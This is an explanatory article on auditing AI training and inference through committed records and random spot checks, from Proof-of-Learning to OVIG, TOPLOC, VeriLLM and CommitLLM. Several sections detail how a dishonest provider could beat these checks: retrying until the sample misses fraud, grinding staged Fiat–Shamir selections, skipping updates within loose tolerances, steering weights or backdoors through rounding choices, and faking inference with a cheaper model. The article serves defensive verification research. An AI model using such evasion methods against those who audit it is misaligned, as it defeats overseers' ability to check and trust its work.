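### Withdrawing and trying again

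Drawing the selection after the commitment doesn't prevent retries if the prover can withdraw its commitment. Suppose a prover sends a root, sees that the selection includes a false segment, reports a mistake in its records and sends a new root. If the verifier accepts this every time, the prover again needs about 21 attempts on average. At one attempt a day, it would pass after about three weeks.

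The strictest remedy is to allow only one submission per run, as Lim and Yong do for each inference request. A prover that withdraws after the audited steps are selected then fails the audit. This may be too harsh for training, since an honest run can also fail an audit, for example because of a hardware fault.

Nguyen and colleagues let a scientist try again, but their ledger records every attempt and its verdict, so readers can see whether a run passed on the first attempt or the twenty-first. If the verifier audits 29 segments each time, a prover who fakes a tenth of the run on every attempt has a 64 percent chance of passing at least once in 21 attempts. The verifier can also limit the number of attempts in advance and enlarge the sample to match. To keep the total probability of missing the fraud below 5 percent over ten attempts, it has to audit 51 segments each time. The limit works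 only if the prover can't submit the same run under another name or to a different verifier that doesn't know of the earlier attempts.

A deposit that the prover loses with each failed attempt also helps. The dishonest prover fails about 20 times before it succeeds, so a deposit of $50,000 per attempt would use up the $1 million it hoped to save.

The verifier can also make the prover start over. Zhao and colleagues derive the training seed from the latest block, mainly so that nobody can submit work prepared in advance. If the verifier requires a new seed like this for every attempt, the data order changes and the prover can't reuse old segments. A prover who fakes a tenth of the $10 million run would then spend $9 million on each attempt, and about $190 million on average until one passes, to save $1 million. The same rule would force an honest prover whose run failed because of a faulty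 chip to spend another $10 million.

### Selections revealed in stages

The epoch-by-epoch audit of Nguyen and colleagues saves storage, but it also reveals the selection piece by piece. They point out that this is unsafe if the total number of checks is fixed. Once all k checks have appeared, the prover knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

Suppose the 10,000 segments form 100 epochs of 100 segments each, and the verifier spreads 29 checks at random over the run. In about 75 percent of runs, no check falls in the last epoch. On average, almost three epochs remain after the last check, and a prover who counts the checks can fabricate those epochs without risk. These epochs determine the final model, so a prover who wants to substitute other weights can wait until the last check has passed. Even before then, the prover can work out from the count how closely the verifier will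 examine the remaining segments.

To fix this, Nguyen and colleagues propose selecting each segment independently with the same probability, here 29 in 10,000. The prover then learns nothing from the earlier epochs about which later segments will be audited. The last epoch still escapes the audit about 75 percent of the time, but when the prover commits, it can't know whether this will happen, and if it fabricates the whole epoch it has about a 25 percent chance of getting caught.

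The number of checks now varies from run to run, usually between 18 and 40. This makes the audit slightly weaker, because a small sample loses more detection than a large one gains. If 1,000 segments are false, the prover passes with probability

```
(1 − 0.0029)^1,000 = 5.5 percent
```

compared with 4.7 percent for a fixed sample of 29. Raising the average to 30 checks brings it back below 5 percent.

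The verifier could also draw a fixed number of segments from every epoch. If it checks one segment in each of 29 equal epochs, the prover always knows how many checks remain, but it also knows that every epoch will contain one. The probability of passing is still at most (1 − s)^29, however the prover distributes its false segments.

In a staged audit, the verifier also needs a rule for interruptions. Large training runs crash often. Cankaya and colleagues cite 419 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. A prover who sees an unfavorable selection could blame a crash, return to the previous epoch and commit again. To prevent this, the verifier can treat each commitment as final once it arrives and require the prover to resume from the last committed state.

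Grinding becomes a much worse problem when Fiat–Shamir is used in a staged audit. Kaltofen warns that repeated use of the method can be insecure, and a staged audit shows one way this can happen. Suppose that a run has 29 stages, and that the hash of each stage's commitment selects 29 of that stage's segments to check. A prover who fakes a tenth of every stage can work on one stage at a time, trying about 21 commitments before one passes and then moving on to the next stage. It gets through all 29 stages after roughly 600 tries, whereas it would need nearly 2^128 if a single commitment had to pass all 841 checks. Each stage therefore needs enough checks to resist grinding on its own, unless its selection comes from a source that the prover can't query at will.

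## How is it used to check AI training?

Researchers have tested audits of training on whole networks with a few hundred thousand parameters and on parts of a language model with four billion parameters. An honest rerun of a segment often gives slightly different weights, so the verifier has to distinguish rounding errors from fraud. Much of the research is about how to do that.

### Checking one segment

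If the audit selects segment 4,127 of the example run, the verifier checks the opened record against the Merkle root, loads the committed weights and optimizer state, and reruns the segment's hundred updates on the listed batches in order.

The verifier then measures how far its result is from the committed one. Nguyen and colleagues use the formula

```
error = ‖ŵ − w'‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖
```

where w stands for the starting weights, w' for the committed final weights and ŵ for the final weights that the verifier computed. The double bars mean the straight-line distance. If the hundred updates move the weights a distance of 2 and the verifier ends up 0.002 away from the committed weights, the error is 0.001. If the prover skipped the segment and recorded the starting weights again as the final ones, w' equals w and the error is exactly 1.

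### From a hash tree to Proof-of-Learning

Berghoff (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed an audit of this kind in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*. It is meant to guard against poisoning, in which an attacker adds specially made training data to manipulate the model. Tests of the finished model are unlikely to reveal poisoning, so the audit checks the training itself. The trainer puts the checkpoints, the batch lists and hashes of the data into a hash tree and signs the root. The verifier then recomputes randomly chosen transitions between checkpoints. Berghoff warned that nobody must know beforehand which transitions will be chosen.

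Berghoff also described how an attacker could concentrate data poisoning in one segment. The prover claims that the segment contains the usual hundred updates, but runs thousands of updates on poisoned data and commits to the result. The verifier can be sure of the number of updates only by recomputing that segment. In Berghoff's example, a verifier that checks 50 of 2,500 transitions has a 90 percent chance of missing an attacker who falsified five of them. The verifier could focus on segments in which the weights moved unusually far, but the attacker can spread the change over several segments by falsifying their records too.

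*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar record, designed mainly so that a model's owner can prove they trained it if someone steals it. The owner logs the weights at regular intervals along with the batches used, encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it. A thief who has the final weights could train them for a few more updates and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random starting point. The verifier therefore tests statistically whether the starting weights look random. In experiments, a small network's weights stopped passing this test after seven updates on average, and a larger network's after a single update. If the training started from an existing model, the owner needs a proof for that model as well.

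In the early scheme mentioned above, the verifier recomputed only the largest updates and accepted any result within a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues recount that later researchers showed a forger could construct logs that pass this check with less computation than honest training requires. Random selection keeps the forger from predicting which updates will be checked, but the tolerance is harder to remove because honest provers would fail without it.

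### Why honest runs differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

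Training consists largely of such sums, and a graphics chip divides each operation among thousands of threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how the hardware changes the order of additions. Chips with different numbers of processing units divide a matrix multiplication into different pieces. Threads also wait different lengths of time for their data, so the chip may schedule them in a different order.

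Software also affects the arithmetic. Chip makers supply several kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation) for the same multiplication, and a library chooses among them. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the kernels chosen for Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100 chips add in different orders. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that Nvidia's standard library chooses a kernel by matrix size, so even a change in batch size can change the arithmetic.

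Agreeing on a random seed doesn't solve this. In the language-model runs of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the seed determined only the order of the data, not how the chips added numbers when computing updates for the attention layers or combining results from several chips.

These differences are tiny at first but grow during training. Jia and colleagues repeated the training of a small image classifier from the same starting weights with the same batches, and measured the distance between the original and the rerun as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. It was 0.1 percent after one update and 96 percent after the complete run of 200 epochs. Settings that force the software to use deterministic algorithms reduced the final figure to 57 percent, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage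 point. On a larger classifier, these settings didn't help at all.

A verifier therefore can't repeat a whole run and compare the final models unless both parties control the rounding. This is one reason audits rerun short segments instead.

### A test on 2,700 small runs

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested random selection and a tolerance together on three small networks, each with between 100,000 and 500,000 parameters. One separated signal from background in particle-physics data, one told cats from dogs in photos, and one compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. The tests included 2,700 simulated scientists' runs, with 1,620 in the main experiment and 1,080 in two control experiments.

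The main experiment included 405 honest runs and 405 runs of each of three attacks. In the first attack, the scientist reversed the sign of some entries in every gradient (the list of numbers from which the optimizer computes an update). In the second, the scientist trained on corrupted data. In the third, the scientist skipped the last 10, 30 or 50 percent of the run and filled the record with copies of the last genuine checkpoint. The verifier checked ten segments of 50 updates each.

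It rejected every run with reversed signs or corrupted data. These attacks falsify every segment, so checking one would have been enough. Runs with skipped training could pass if the sample missed the skipped part:

| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass, at most | Measured, across the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The photo classifier had the highest pass rate, with 22 of the 45 runs that were one-tenth fabricated passing. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment. The exact probability of this was 30 percent, but it happened in 47 percent of the 45 runs. If the draws were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 70 tries. Since the experiment had nine such groups, this is weak evidence against the formula. The 22nd run, described earlier, stopped partway through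 a segment and passed because of a loose tolerance.

Committing one epoch at a time reduced the prover's storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but verifying a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training it again. Recomputing ten segments took no more than 1.4 seconds. Most of the work was a full training run that the verifier did itself to set the tolerance and build a statistical test. For this test, the prover reports 15 or 16 summary statistics for every update, and the verifier checks whether they resemble those from its own run.

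The statistical test caught strong sign reversals, but a forger could beat it by copying statistics from genuine training. Given a random forged run and a random honest one, a detector picked the forged run as more suspicious at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Recomputation alone did as well as both tests together on two of the networks, and slightly better on the photo classifier, where the statistical test wrongly rejected some honest runs. A verifier that only needs to stop these attacks could therefore drop the statistical test, and perhaps set the tolerance from a much shorter run. The savings matter for large models, because at the same ratio, verifying the $10 million run would cost $15 million to $23 million.

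The experiments leave out several difficulties of a real audit. Nguyen and colleagues tested only one way of fabricating a run, and they didn't test forged records designed to pass recomputation. They also didn't build the ledger that scientists would commit to. Each network had at most half a million parameters, so the results don't show what tolerance a large language model would need.

### What a tolerance lets through

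To set the tolerance, Nguyen and colleagues had the verifier rerun segments of its own training and multiply the largest error by ten. For the photo classifier, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's run. About 3 percent of honest photo-classifier runs still failed the recomputation because their rounding errors were larger than any the verifier had seen in its own training.

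The loosest of these tolerances would let a forger skip much of the training. The run that stopped partway through a segment missed only 30 percent of the segment's updates but had an error of 0.58, because successive updates don't all point in the same direction. If their directions were unrelated, the distance covered would grow with the square root of the number of updates, and the error would be √0.3, or about 0.55, close to the measured value.

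By the same estimate, a forger who stopped after 30 of the 50 updates in every segment would have an error of about 0.63. The tolerance in that case was 0.65, so this forger could skip 40 percent of the training and probably pass an audit of any size. With a tolerance of 0.05, skipping even one update per segment would give an error of about 0.14 and fail. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this attack, but it shows why a formula for the sample size is of little use without a tight tolerance.

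A malicious prover could also do all the training but push the weights slightly in each segment toward a model it prefers. If the tolerance is 0.05 of the distance that one segment moves the weights, the pushes in 10,000 segments can add up to 500 times that distance. An honest run whose segments moved in unrelated directions would end only about 100 times that distance from its start. Real training would counteract some of the pushes, but checking more segments wouldn't expose them, because each push is within the tolerance.

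*OVIG*, the protocol for paid training, makes such pushes harder with a stricter comparison. The verifier reruns an interval of the training, then computes the gradient on the same batch twice, once at its own final weights and once at the committed ones. It compares the two gradients entry by entry and sorts the differences by size. The median difference, the largest one and about 20 other points in this ranking must each stay below a limit. The verifier checks many points because a single overall distance can stay small even when a few entries change a lot, and it compares gradients because some training settings shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights.

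The model's owner or an independent service sets the limits by running honest training on different chips, recording the largest differences and multiplying them by three. *OVIG* used ten types of graphics chip from two manufacturers.

Before anyone chooses which intervals to audit, the provider posts one Merkle root for the final model and another for the states at all the interval boundaries. Each boundary state appears only once in the second tree, which prevents the provider from splicing different runs together. The protocol then hashes both roots with a random value that didn't exist when the provider posted them, such as a later block's hash, and uses the result to choose the intervals. A committee recomputes those intervals and decides by majority.

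*OVIG* shows why a customer can't rely on testing the finished model. An attacker tried to change an image classifier's predictions for ten chosen inputs and a language model's predictions for another ten, and succeeded every time. The image classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent.

The gradient comparison caught every provider that dropped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed at lower precision or altered the inputs. In a harder test, the provider knew the limits. It added a gradient that favored a chosen wrong answer and made this addition as large as it could without failing the check. The table shows how often it changed the prediction when the verifier instead used a tolerance on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning:

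| Updates per interval | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

With the gradient comparison, the attack failed in all of these cases. This is good evidence that a tolerance can be tight enough to stop a particular attack without rejecting most honest work, but a provider might find a better attack. The experiments also measured detection only in intervals that the verifier checked.

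Long intervals between saved states greatly reduce the storage an audit needs. For a modeled run of a million updates, keeping only every 2,000th state reduces storage from about 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. If a committee of five checks 5 percent of such a run, total computation rises by 14.3 percent. The committee would check only 25 of the 500 intervals, so a provider that falsifies one interval has a 95 percent chance of escaping detection. *OVIG* relies on deposits to deter this, and calculates that the provider would have to deposit $493, or $2,436 if the committee checked only 1 percent.

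False alarms were rare on single intervals but would be more likely over a whole audit. With limits set on a dataset of math problems, the verifier wrongly rejected 1.1 percent of honest intervals from a general instruction dataset. If such errors were independent, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 intervals 24 percent of the time. The deposit calculation assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent for the whole audit, so the parties would need to set the limits on data similar to their own. In the attack tests, where the limits were set this way, the verifier rejected no honest intervals.

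These results come from fine-tuning, mostly of small parts of the models. For Qwen3-4B, the cost estimate covers training only one component, which has 25 million parameters. The protocol does not cover attacks on the optimizer's state, which can steer the weights, as the discussion of commitments showed.

### Paying provers to be honest

Zhao and colleagues fix the random seeds and require an exact match, so they don't need a tolerance. As in *OVIG*, the prover commits before the verifier draws the stages it will check. They aim only to make skipping work unprofitable, which is more modest than making every fraud likely to fail.

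They prove that a prover who only wants to save money will train honestly if the verifier checks a number of stages that grows with the logarithm of the run's length. If the reward is twice the cost of training, the verifier is honest and no other provers compete for the job, their formula requires 16 checks for a run of 1,000 stages and 30 for a run of a million. This holds even if a cheater who gets caught loses only the reward. If the cheater also pays a fine or forfeits a deposit, a constant number of checks is enough for a run of any length. These measures don't deter a prover who would pay to get a manipulated model accepted.

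Zhao and colleagues trained two small image classifiers for 1,000 stages each. Provers who submitted someone else's model, invented the record or altered the training process failed even when the verifier checked only one stage. The only cheaters who ever passed were those who trained some stages honestly and skipped others. But the experiments ran on one computer, so they don't show whether honest results would match exactly on different chips. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different machines may round differently, and suggest using high precision with a tolerance too small for any meaningful attack, which brings back the problem of choosing a tolerance.

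### Making honest runs match exactly

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical results from different chips by recording how the trainer rounded. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each operation, such as one layer of the network. The chips usually differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit result, and rounding removes the difference. Rounding doesn't remove the difference when a result is almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. For example, if one chip gets 2.4999 and the other gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records whether it rounded up or down when a result is near the halfway point, and the verifier rounds the same way.

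With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights throughout the training of an image classifier with 23 million parameters and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Because the weights match exactly, the verifier can compare hashes, and a prover who skips even one update in a checked segment fails the audit. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

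The trainer must store many rounding choices because it doesn't know which ones the verifier will need. For GPT-2, they took up about 20 megabytes per update, or 20 terabytes for a million updates, although the verifier needed only about 20 corrections per update. *OVIG* compared the two methods for training one component of Qwen3-4B and found that recording the rounding added 4.75 times as much verification overhead and required 1,149 times as much storage. The gap is large partly because the trainer must record choices for the whole model even if it changes only a small part.

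Recorded rounding also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If it knows which chip the verifier uses, it can find results close to the halfway point on both chips and round them either way. With n such results, it can choose among 2^n runs, all of which pass. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it can't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every run uses the agreed data and settings. They found that rounding changed the model much less than reordering the data did. Still, a trainer could try many versions and keep one with a flaw it likes. The researchers leave a full analysis to future work.

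Both parties could instead use a library such as RepOps, from *Verde*, to fix the order of all the additions. The prover then has no tolerance to exploit and no rounding choices to manipulate. Fixing the order may slow the computation, because programmers normally choose the order that best suits each chip. Also, if a memory error changes one bit in an honest segment, the hash won't match, and the verifier can't tell from the hash alone whether the cause was a hardware fault or fraud.

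### How reproducible are large runs?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers can make large training runs reproducible, but ordinary runs aren't. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the entire training software for its DeepSeek-V4 model deterministic to the bit. DeepSeek did this by replacing Nvidia's matrix-multiplication library with its own and, where possible, avoiding a technique that splits sums differently depending on the batch size. A developer of frontier models can therefore meet the condition for comparing hashes, at least on its own hardware.

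An outside verifier's chips may be different from the prover's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents ReproFuse, software that produces identical bits on three generations of Nvidia chips for the linear layers that do much of a language model's arithmetic. The tests only covered running a model, though, and training also requires computing gradients and combining them across many chips.

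The number of chips also matters. A developer might train on thousands of chips, while a verifier would prefer to recompute a few segments slowly on a hundred. Unless the software fixes the order of additions regardless of how many chips share the work, the verifier's result will differ slightly from the developer's. The verifier would then need to allow a tolerance, even if each party's own runs are perfectly repeatable.

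Without such preparation, a verifier can sometimes reproduce only the starting weights of a run exactly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* examined models from DataDecide, a published collection of language models, the largest with at least a billion parameters. For each run it tested from the collection's main data recipe, one random seed reproduced every starting weight exactly, while other seeds matched only a few weights that always start at one. A verifier can therefore check a declared starting point exactly, which is stronger than the statistical test in Proof-of-Learning. But the published checkpoints didn't include the training settings, so an auditor can't recompute even a single update.

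Regulators don't yet have audits like these. Many rules for frontier AI apply above a certain amount of training compute. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that enforcing these rules still depends on developers' own reports because no technical method for verifying training exists. They propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would also let developers avoid opening checkpoints that contain the model's weights.

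## How is it used to check AI inference?

A customer who pays for answers from Llama 70B, an open language model, receives text and can't tell whether the provider ran that model on the prompt they sent. The provider may have run a smaller model, rounded the numbers more coarsely to save memory, or put its own instructions in front of the prompt. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) point out in *TOPLOC* that each of these changes can save the provider money or serve its commercial aims without the customer's knowledge. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) add that further training on as few as 100 examples can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that a provider could quietly serve such a version to avoid annoying its users.

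An answer takes seconds to compute, while a training run takes weeks, so a verifier with suitable chips can recompute a whole answer. But it can't recompute all of a provider's answers, and most customers don't have the chips. Audits of inference therefore sample answers, steps within an answer, or both.

### Committing to the model and to the answer

The provider has to make two commitments. Before it sells any answers, it publishes a Merkle root of the model's weights. With each answer, it sends another Merkle root, computed over the activations, which are the numbers it claims the network's neurons output while producing that answer. The weights determine what each neuron should have output, given its inputs.

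If the weights are public, anyone can download them and compute the first root. If they are secret, customers have to take the root from the provider. An audit can then show that every customer gets the same model over time, but the root could belong to any model. As Lim and Yong note, a commitment binds the provider to particular weights but doesn't verify the name under which it sells them. The commitment can still be useful to a regulator. Suppose a bank's lending model passes a bias test, but the bank uses a more biased model for real applicants. If the regulator keeps the root of the model it tested, it can check the bank's decisions against that root.

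Some companies already commit to the weights they serve. Tinfoil (2026), which hosts AI models, lets clients verify on each request that it is using a specific set of weights. It does this with secure hardware, which clients have to trust instead of auditing random steps.

When Anchuri and colleagues measured their protocol on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the record of activations for 64 tokens consisted of 192 tables, each with 64 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 50 million numbers in total. The provider keeps the tables and sends the root.

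### From random neurons to random paths

A neuron multiplies each activation that feeds into it by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function φ to the sum. Suppose φ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If a neuron has inputs 4 and 1 with weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so the activation is also 1. A trace that gives this neuron an activation of 3 is false.

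The simplest audit would check randomly chosen neurons in this way. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri and colleagues gave up this idea because the differences between two models in their experiments typically appeared only in the late layers. A check in an early layer would therefore probably pass even if the answer was wrong.

They instead have the verifier follow a path through the whole network:

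1. The provider sends the answer and the root of the activations.
2. The verifier sends a random number, from which both sides derive a path. It starts at a random neuron in the output layer, moves to a random one of the neurons that feed into it, and continues back to the input.
3. For each neuron j on the path, the provider opens its activation, the activations of all neurons that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
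4. The verifier checks every opening and tests whether, for each j,

```
ã_j = φ( Σ_i  w_ij × ã_i )
```

Here w_ij is the published weight between neurons i and j, and the tilde marks an activation that the provider claims and may have invented. The verifier accepts the answer if the equation holds at every neuron on the path.

A path crosses every layer, so it can't miss a layer in which all the neurons are false. Checking one random neuron in a network of 32 equal layers would have only a 1 in 32 chance of finding such a layer. The path must also start with the customer's prompt and end with the answer the customer received, which limits what the provider can invent.

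The check takes little computation. On Llama-2-7B, a path requires 192 rows of 4,096 activations, so the verifier does fewer than a million multiplications, compared with about 7 billion to generate a single token.

### What the path test can detect

Anchuri and colleagues first tested whether different models have different activations when they give the same answer. They trained two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They ran the two models on 3,522 pictures that both recognized as dogs and drew 50 random paths for each picture. At each layer, they applied the first model's weights once to its own activations and once to the other model's, and measured the gap between the results. The average gap along a path was never below 0.070.

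They then compared Llama-2-7B with its further-trained chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5 percent. On 25 short texts, the average gap rose from 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge traces connecting the promised model's weights to a false answer, but every attempt failed, across millions of paths.

These gaps show how far the activations are from those of an honest run. A verifier doesn't have an honest run to compare against, so it can test only whether each activation follows from the ones before it. The two measures should agree for a substitute whose weights differ in every layer. But if a provider falsified one layer and computed the rest with the right weights, all later layers would differ from the honest run, while only the false layer would fail the verifier's test. The experiments are therefore better evidence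 that traces differ than that a random path will expose every kind of forgery.

Anchuri and colleagues claim what they call other-model soundness only for the kinds of model they tested. This means that the verifier will probably notice if the provider runs a model that behaves very differently and commits to that model's real activations. They prove that the probability of missing such a substitution is at most the probability that two models give very different outputs but have similar activations, plus the probability that the test overlooks a difference between the activations. Both probabilities have to come from experiments, because nobody has proved that different models must have very different activations. The researchers also warn that a provider might exploit the larger rounding errors of low-precision models.

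The paper leaves open whether the method can stop a provider who invents both the answer and the trace. If the provider falsifies one neuron in a layer of N, a random path has only a 1/N chance of finding it.

Suppose the provider runs Llama-2-7B honestly except that it raises the final score of one token, so that a medical report says "benign" where the model would have written "malignant". The model has 32,000 output neurons, one for each token it can choose, and only one of them has a false value. A single path has a one in 32,000 chance of catching this, so the verifier would need about 96,000 paths for a 95 percent chance. At 3.4 megabytes each, those paths would total 326 gigabytes, while the entire model is only about 14. A verifier who needs that much certainty would do better to download the model and run it.

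For the threat it addresses, the test is very fast. On a desktop computer with an RTX 3090 graphics chip, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, preparing each opening took 0.007 milliseconds and verifying the result took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof, though newer proof systems are much faster. The path test sends more data than zkLLM, 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes. About half of this is weights, because the customer holds only their root. The test also needs a live verifier or another outside source of randomness. Because a cheater can sometimes pass by luck, it isn't surprising that Anchuri and colleagues consider it an open problem to derive the path safely from the provider's own commitment.

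### Rerunning the whole answer

A second party that has the model can check an answer in much less time than the provider took to write it. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights from memory. For a reply of 1,000 tokens from a model with 16 gigabytes of weights, that adds up to 16 terabytes. The verifier already has the finished text, so it can process all the tokens in one pass and read the weights once. It does about as many multiplications as the provider, but the chip spends far less time waiting for data. (A busy provider answers many users at once and shares each reading of the weights among them, which makes the verifier's advantage smaller.)

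Ong and colleagues use this protocol in *TOPLOC*. The provider sends a small fingerprint of its activations with every answer. Another provider reruns some of the answers and compares fingerprints. The first provider doesn't know which answers will be rerun, so it has to produce an honest fingerprint for all of them. Ong and colleagues report that checking can be up to 100 times faster than the original generation.

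Different chips round differently, so ordinary hashes of the activations wouldn't reliably match even when the provider is honest. Ong and colleagues found that rounding affects small activations much more than large ones. For every 32 tokens, the provider therefore takes the 128 largest values in the network's last hidden layer, along with their positions. To save space, it finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and sends the coefficients, which take up 258 bytes. For Llama-3.1-8B, all the layer's values would take up 262 kilobytes, about a thousand times as much. The verifier computes its own 128 largest values, compares them with the polynomial and accepts small differences.

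In tests with three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, this method detected every change of model or prompt and every reduction in precision, and it never rejected an honest answer. It also worked when the prover and the verifier used different chips. But *VeriLLM*, which compares the two systems, points out that a customer who can't run the model has to trust whoever reruns it.

A dishonest provider can also exploit the speed of a single pass. It can write the answer with a cheap model, run the promised model once over the finished text, and commit to the resulting activations. A verifier who compares only activations will accept them because they are genuine, even though the promised model might have written something else. Ong and colleagues list sampling and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one, among the limitations of their method.

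To close this gap, the verifier also has to check that each token follows from the model's scores. This check is easy if the model always picks the token with the highest score. If it picks at random, the commitment must include the random numbers. The provider must not choose these numbers itself, because it could then search for ones that produce the words it wants.

*VeriLLM* applies the same single pass to a network of mutually untrusted machines. The network divides the model's layers among groups of machines. In each group, one machine computes the answer and several others verify it. For every token, the computing machine signs a Merkle root of its results and sends them on through a scheduler, which also signs the root. If the results change along the way, the signatures show who is responsible.

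The verifiers in this system are audited too, and must also commit, which keeps them from approving answers without checking. Each verifier reruns the text and commits to a Merkle root of its own results. After it commits, a verifiable random function chooses the positions it must open. A program on a blockchain compares the opened values with those of the computing machine and takes the verifier's deposit if they differ by more than a set tolerance.

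A committee of verifiers can still be corrupt. If 30 percent of a large network is dishonest, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority 16 percent of the time. A machine that such a committee wrongly rejects can appeal once to a newly drawn committee. *VeriLLM* uses game theory to argue that the possibility of an appeal is enough to make honest voting the only stable outcome, as long as most machines in the whole network are honest. The argument assumes that verifiers try to maximize their earnings, so it may not hold for those who would take a loss to get a false answer accepted.

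*VeriLLM* reports that verification takes about 1 percent as much computation as inference. This figure comes from dividing the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and reply, so it is 1 percent only when the reply is 99 times as long as the prompt. It applies to each verifier separately.

### Checking the arithmetic without repeating it

In April 2026, the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems (CCSD) in Argentina presented *CommitLLM*, which lets customers use an ordinary processor to check answers from models with public weights. Federico Carrone, Diego Kingston, Manuel Puebla and Mauro Toscano developed it with the software company LambdaClass.

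In LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, the provider runs the model as usual and returns a short receipt with each answer. The receipt commits the provider to the activations, the prompt, the settings and the random numbers used to pick tokens. Later the verifier may name certain tokens and layers, and the provider opens the data for those.

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying a table of weights W by a list of activations x. To check the result y, the verifier uses a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s:

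```
v = r W              computed once, from secret random numbers r
r · y = v · x        checked for each claimed result y
```

If y is W x, then r · y equals r W x, which is v · x. If y is wrong, r · y and v · x match only if the random numbers cancel the error, which is very unlikely with arithmetic modulo a large prime. For a table with 8,192 rows and columns, as in Llama 70B, the check takes 16,384 multiplications instead of 67 million.

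The verifier picks r before the provider commits, which is safe because r stays secret. A provider who knew r could change two entries of y so that r · y stayed the same.

The models in these tests use 8-bit whole numbers for weights and activations, so this check needs no tolerance. The exception is attention, the part of the network that combines information from different tokens. Graphics chips compute attention with rounded decimals, so the verifier accepts small differences when it repeats that part. In tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, more than 99.8 percent of the resulting 8-bit values matched to within one step, but the largest difference was nine steps. A provider could try to hide changes within that range.

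CCSD reports that keeping the records slows generation by 12 to 14 percent, and that a routine check of Llama 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per token. According to LambdaClass, the slowdown doesn't include building the final commitment, which takes longer and which the prototype doesn't yet do in the background. The routine check covers only 10 of the model's 80 layers, so if the verifier picks these at random and one layer is false, the check will miss it seven times out of eight. Checking all the layers for one token takes about 10 milliseconds. Routine checks also test only a sample of the stored results for earlier tokens, which attention depends on, so a verifier who suspects fraud has to ask for a deeper audit.

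The four methods differ in who does the checking and in what the customer has to believe:

| Method | What the provider commits to | When it learns what the verifier will check | Who recomputes, and how much | Reported cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path test of Anchuri and colleagues | All activations | After sending the root | The customer, one neuron per layer | 5.8 ms to commit, 12.44 ms to verify | A false answer leaves errors on most paths |
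| *CommitLLM* | Activations, prompt, settings and random numbers | After sending the receipt | The customer, for selected tokens and layers | 12–14% slower generation, 1.3 ms per token to check | The verifier's random numbers stay secret, and the tolerance for attention is tight enough |
| *VeriLLM* | Results of each group of layers, for every token | After all commitments are final | Randomly chosen machines, for the whole answer | About 1% of inference | Most machines in the network are honest |
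| *TOPLOC* | The 128 largest final activations per 32 tokens | After sending the fingerprint | Another provider, for whole answers | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, checks up to 100 times faster than generation | Whoever reruns the answer is honest, and the tolerance separates rounding from cheating |

Other designs change the commitment itself. *TensorCommitments* (2026) replaces the Merkle tree with a tree that uses polynomials. The Merkle tree is faster to build, but in the reported test the new tree cut verification time from 17 seconds to 12 milliseconds.

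### Many answers, or one that matters

A test that often misses a false answer can still expose a provider who cheats regularly. Suppose a provider sends a million answers a day and uses a cheaper model for 1 percent of them. An auditor checks one answer in 10,000, using a test that detects a substitution half the time. On average, the auditor checks one substituted answer a day and catches one every two days. After six days and about 600 checks out of 6 million answers, the auditor has a 95 percent chance of having caught the provider.

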